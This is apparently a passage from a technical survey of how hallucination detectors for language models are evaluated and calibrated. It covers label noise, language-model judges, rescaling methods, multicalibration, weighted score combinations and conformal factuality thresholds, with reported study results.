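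Labelling errors don't always favour one detector over another. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes errors that are independent of a detector's score from errors that correlate with it.

Let *a* be the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong, and *b* the share of answers labelled right that really are right. If the labeller's errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, then

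measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

With *a* and *b* both at 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74, and one of 0.70 as 0.66. Every detector looks worse than it is, but their ranking stays the same.

When labelling errors correlate with a detector's scores, a detector that can't tell correct answers from wrong ones can appear to work. For example, in a test set of 500 short and 500 long answers, with exactly half of each group correct, a detector that flags long answers has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the labeller marks every wrong answer as wrong but also marks 60% of the correct long answers as wrong, the detector's measured AUROC is 0.66.

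Santilli and colleagues found this pattern when they compared eight detectors under seven labelling methods, using four models and four datasets. They also had four people label each of 450 answers. Counting the words or characters in an answer was competitive under most overlap-based labels, but came last under labels from a language model judge. The rankings of sequence probability, perplexity and trained probes also changed sharply. Sequence probability shares ROUGE-L's bias against long answers.

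Janiak and colleagues still found length useful when a judge labelled the answers. The average length of several sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral and 0.721 for Llama, compared with 0.732 and 0.773 for semantic entropy. Wrong answers may really be longer, because a model that starts with a mistake often elaborates on it. But a judge can be biased against long answers if it marks every added detail as unsupported, and counting refusals as hallucinations may also contribute to the result.

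Biased labels are a greater danger for learned measures, because training adjusts a probe to reproduce the labels it receives. Perplexity shares a labeller's bias only by accident. If the same faulty method labels both the training and the test answers, the probe can learn to treat long answers as wrong and score well for doing so. A test on new questions from the same dataset won't reveal the problem, since the new labels have the same fault.

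### Language models as labellers

Using a language model instead of word overlap to label answers helps only if its instructions match the purpose of the test. Valjakka and colleagues gave 300 questions to each of three models and had a person label the 900 answers for factual correctness. They compared these labels with automatic ones using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two people who labelled the same 300 answers had a kappa of 0.81. The ranges in the table cover the three answering models.

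| Labeller | Told to check support in the reference | Told to check factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.62–0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19–0.53 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 |

With the first set of instructions, GPT-5.4 wrongly marked 144 of Mistral's 300 answers as hallucinations and missed no real hallucinations. Most of these errors disappeared once the instructions stated that a fact missing from a short reference is not necessarily false. Even a capable judge can apply the wrong criterion, so the developer has to check which one it is using. Claude Opus 4.7 apparently applied the intended criterion under the first instructions. ROUGE-L reached only 0.40 to 0.48, even with thresholds chosen to fit the human labels. Those thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3 or 0.5.

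Judges are more accurate when answers are short and in a fixed format. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) required models to put one final answer in a box, and the judge's verdict differed from a person's in only one of the 100 outputs checked.

Test labels from a language model also overstate the accuracy of detectors that resemble it. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues labelled their test answers with a commercial language model, which was right 74.9% of the time. A detector that also prompted a language model, with three worked examples, had an F1 of 0.929 against those labels but only 0.692 against human labels. Training on the model's labels did less harm. On human-labelled test answers, a fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 0.643 after training on the model's labels and 0.663 after training on clean labels.

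Checking a judge against people on a small sample is worthwhile but gives only a rough estimate of how often they agree. If they agree on 90 of 100 answers, the true agreement rate could easily be 6 points higher or lower. The sample also has to show which answers the judge gets wrong, because errors concentrated in long answers do more harm than scattered ones.

### Rescaling with a few labels

Once a developer has trustworthy labels from the place of use, the cheapest thing to do with them is to refit the score. Temperature scaling divides the log odds of the score s by a constant T. Logistic rescaling, also called Platt scaling, fits a slope and a shift:

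temperature: log odds of new score = log odds of s / T

logistic: log odds of new score = a × log odds of s + b

With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. Temperature scaling cannot move a score across 0.5, so if a detector scores every answer above 0.5 and only 30% of the answers are right, the expected calibration error (ECE) stays at 0.2 or more. Adding the shift b removes this limit, but estimating b well requires more labels.

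*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested both methods on eight open models that acted as judges. Each judge stated the probability that another model's answer was correct, on eight tasks including mathematics, coding and summarisation. For every judge and every ordered pair of tasks, the study either fitted the rescaling on the first task and applied it to the second, or fitted it on 16 labelled answers from the second. The last column shows how often rescaling increased the mean squared error of the scores.

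| Rescaling | Labels from new task | ECE | AUROC | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.393 | 0.611 | – |
| Temperature, fitted on another task | 0 | 0.281 | 0.611 | 13% |
| Logistic, fitted on another task | 0 | 0.371 | 0.588 | 34% |
| Temperature, fitted on new task | 16 | 0.254 | 0.611 | 9% |
| Logistic, fitted on new task | 16 | 0.257 | 0.599 | 12% |

As expected from speech recognition, rescaling the confidence scores did not improve how well they ranked answers. Temperature scaling left the AUROC unchanged at 0.611. Logistic rescaling lowered it slightly because some fitted slopes were almost zero, which created ties. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the fitted slope was positive for all 22 combinations of model and task, so the order of the answers never changed.

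Calibration improved but was still poor, though some of the remaining error is noise because each task had only 24 test answers. More labels would probably help. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) varied the number of labels, though for a model that makes fixed kinds of decision rather than one that detects hallucinations. With temperature scaling, average ECE was 0.089 with 10 labels per group of decisions and improved only to 0.078 with 320. Logistic rescaling overtook it at 40 labels per group and reached 0.046 with 320. The best method also depends on the task, since *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that temperature scaling could raise ECE by as much as 0.18.

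The poor results for logistic rescaling fitted on another task make sense, because the shift b partly reflects how often answers were right on that task. Using rescaling fitted elsewhere can also make decisions worse. When Afrin and Shihab fitted it on all the other tasks together and still accepted answers that scored at least 0.5, the share accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average loss from the decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

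Any method that works without labels must make assumptions about the new task. Suppose every answer on that task gets the same score. The unlabelled data would look identical whether 25% or 75% of the answers were right, so any single score must be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases.

### Facts about the application

Speech research suggests also using labels to learn what is different about the application. Yu, Li and Deng improved ranking by adding each word's identity as an input. For a language model, the equivalent might be the topic of the question or the type of document.

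Suppose an assistant's answers about billing are right more often than its answers about policy, but both get the same confidence scores. A separate curve for each topic would rank the billing answers higher, as word identity did for "yes" and "no". *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) handles such differences with multicalibration, which adjusts scores until they are approximately calibrated within each of many groups, even if the groups overlap. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applies it to three existing scores, including the probability that a model assigns to "True". The guarantee holds only for the groups the developer defined and for data like the labelled sample. If policy questions become harder, their scores will be too high again.

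Each group also needs its own labels, so ten topics with 40 labels each would need 400 in total. Separate curves may help only a little where one curve already works well. In the code revision study, ECE for two models was 0.04 to 0.05 with one logistic curve and 0.03 to 0.04 with separate curves for clusters of similar cases.

There is little direct evidence that such facts improve the ranking of hallucination scores. The closest evidence comes from probes, which ranked answers much better when trained on labelled examples from the task at hand than when trained on another task. This suggests that local labels improve ranking, but those probes used thousands of internal activations and usually hundreds or thousands of labels, so the result doesn't show how much a developer would gain by adding a topic label to an ordinary confidence score.

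### Tuned combinations of scores

Labels can also be used to weight several scores in a combined detector. Bouchard and Chauhan took a weighted average of scores based on sampled answers, token probabilities and judges, with non-negative weights that added up to 1. They chose the weights that gave the highest AUROC on graded answers, and in a separate test chose the weights and a threshold together to give the highest F1. Each of the six benchmarks had 1,000 graded questions, and they used five-fold cross-validation, tuning on 800 questions and testing on the other 200 in rotation.

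The combination ranked first or second by AUROC on four of the six benchmarks. The gain could be small, as in the F1 results for Gemini 1.0 Pro.

| Benchmark | Best single score | Tuned combination |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| NQ-Open (search questions) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| AI2-ARC (science exams) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| PopQA (facts) | 0.53 | 0.49 |
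| SVAMP (maths) | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The combination was clearly better than the best single score on one benchmark and clearly worse on another. This comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because the best single score differed between benchmarks and was chosen with hindsight. But a developer with 800 graded answers could use them to find the best single score, and would often do about as well as with the combination. Logistic regression did worse than most of the scores it combined.

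The weights are not guaranteed to work for other questions, and a weighted average is not necessarily a probability. The main results don't include a calibration error, so the effect of tuning on calibration is unknown. The weights only change how much each general-purpose score counts and add no new information about the application, which may be why the gains were smaller than those from word identity in speech.

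### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods use labels to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, studied a version that deletes doubtful claims from a long answer. For each of n labelled examples, the software splits the answer into claims, scores them, and finds the lowest threshold above which every claim is true. It then sorts these n thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the one at position

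k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the tolerated error rate. For a new question, the chance that all the remaining claims are true is then at least 1 − α.

With 50 examples and α = 0.1, k is 46. With α = 0.01, k is 51, and since there is no fifty-first threshold, the software must delete everything. A 90% guarantee needs at least 9 examples, a 95% guarantee 19, and a 99% guarantee 99. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples, so even with 50 examples, the actual rate for a 90% target could easily be anywhere from about 81% to 97%.

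The guarantee would hold even with random scores, because the threshold would rise until almost no claims remained, and an empty answer contains no false claims. How well the score ranks true claims above false ones determines how many true claims remain. In the experiments, strict targets often left answers empty or uninformative. The method doesn't change the score's ranking or calibration.

Calibrating a filter to remove false claims requires exchangeability, meaning that the labelled examples and the new questions could swap places without changing the statistics. Researchers broke this condition by calibrating on 50 labelled examples written by GPT-4 and then filtering another model's answers. The share of answers with only true claims could then fall below the target, especially on mathematics problems. Planting plausible false claims in the test answers also made this share drop sharply.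 Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored the target rate, but left many more answers empty.

A claim counts as true here if the labeller accepts it. The study used GPT-5 nano as the labeller, after checking its labels against people's. If a labeller accepts false claims, the 90% guarantee applies only to its labels, and the real rate may be lower.

The guarantee can fail even if the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, used multiple-choice and classification tasks, where the method returns a set of options that should contain the right one 90% of the time. They changed only the sampling temperature and the number of bits used to store the model's weights. In one test of eight small models on exam questions, the sets contained the right option 90.2% of the time when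 these settings matched those used for calibration, but only 63.9% of the time on average when they differed.

Changing the temperature can change which options a method keeps, even though their order stays the same. Suppose three options have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the second is right, and the method keeps every option above 0.25. Halving the temperature changes the probabilities to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the method no longer keeps the right option.

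The effect varied in size, and with some mismatches the sets contained the right option more often than intended. As a cautious remedy, Doula and Mühlhäuser describe calibrating separately under every setting and using whichever threshold keeps the most options. This preserves the guarantee for all the settings tested but makes the sets larger. Customers of a closed model also may not know which settings the provider uses.
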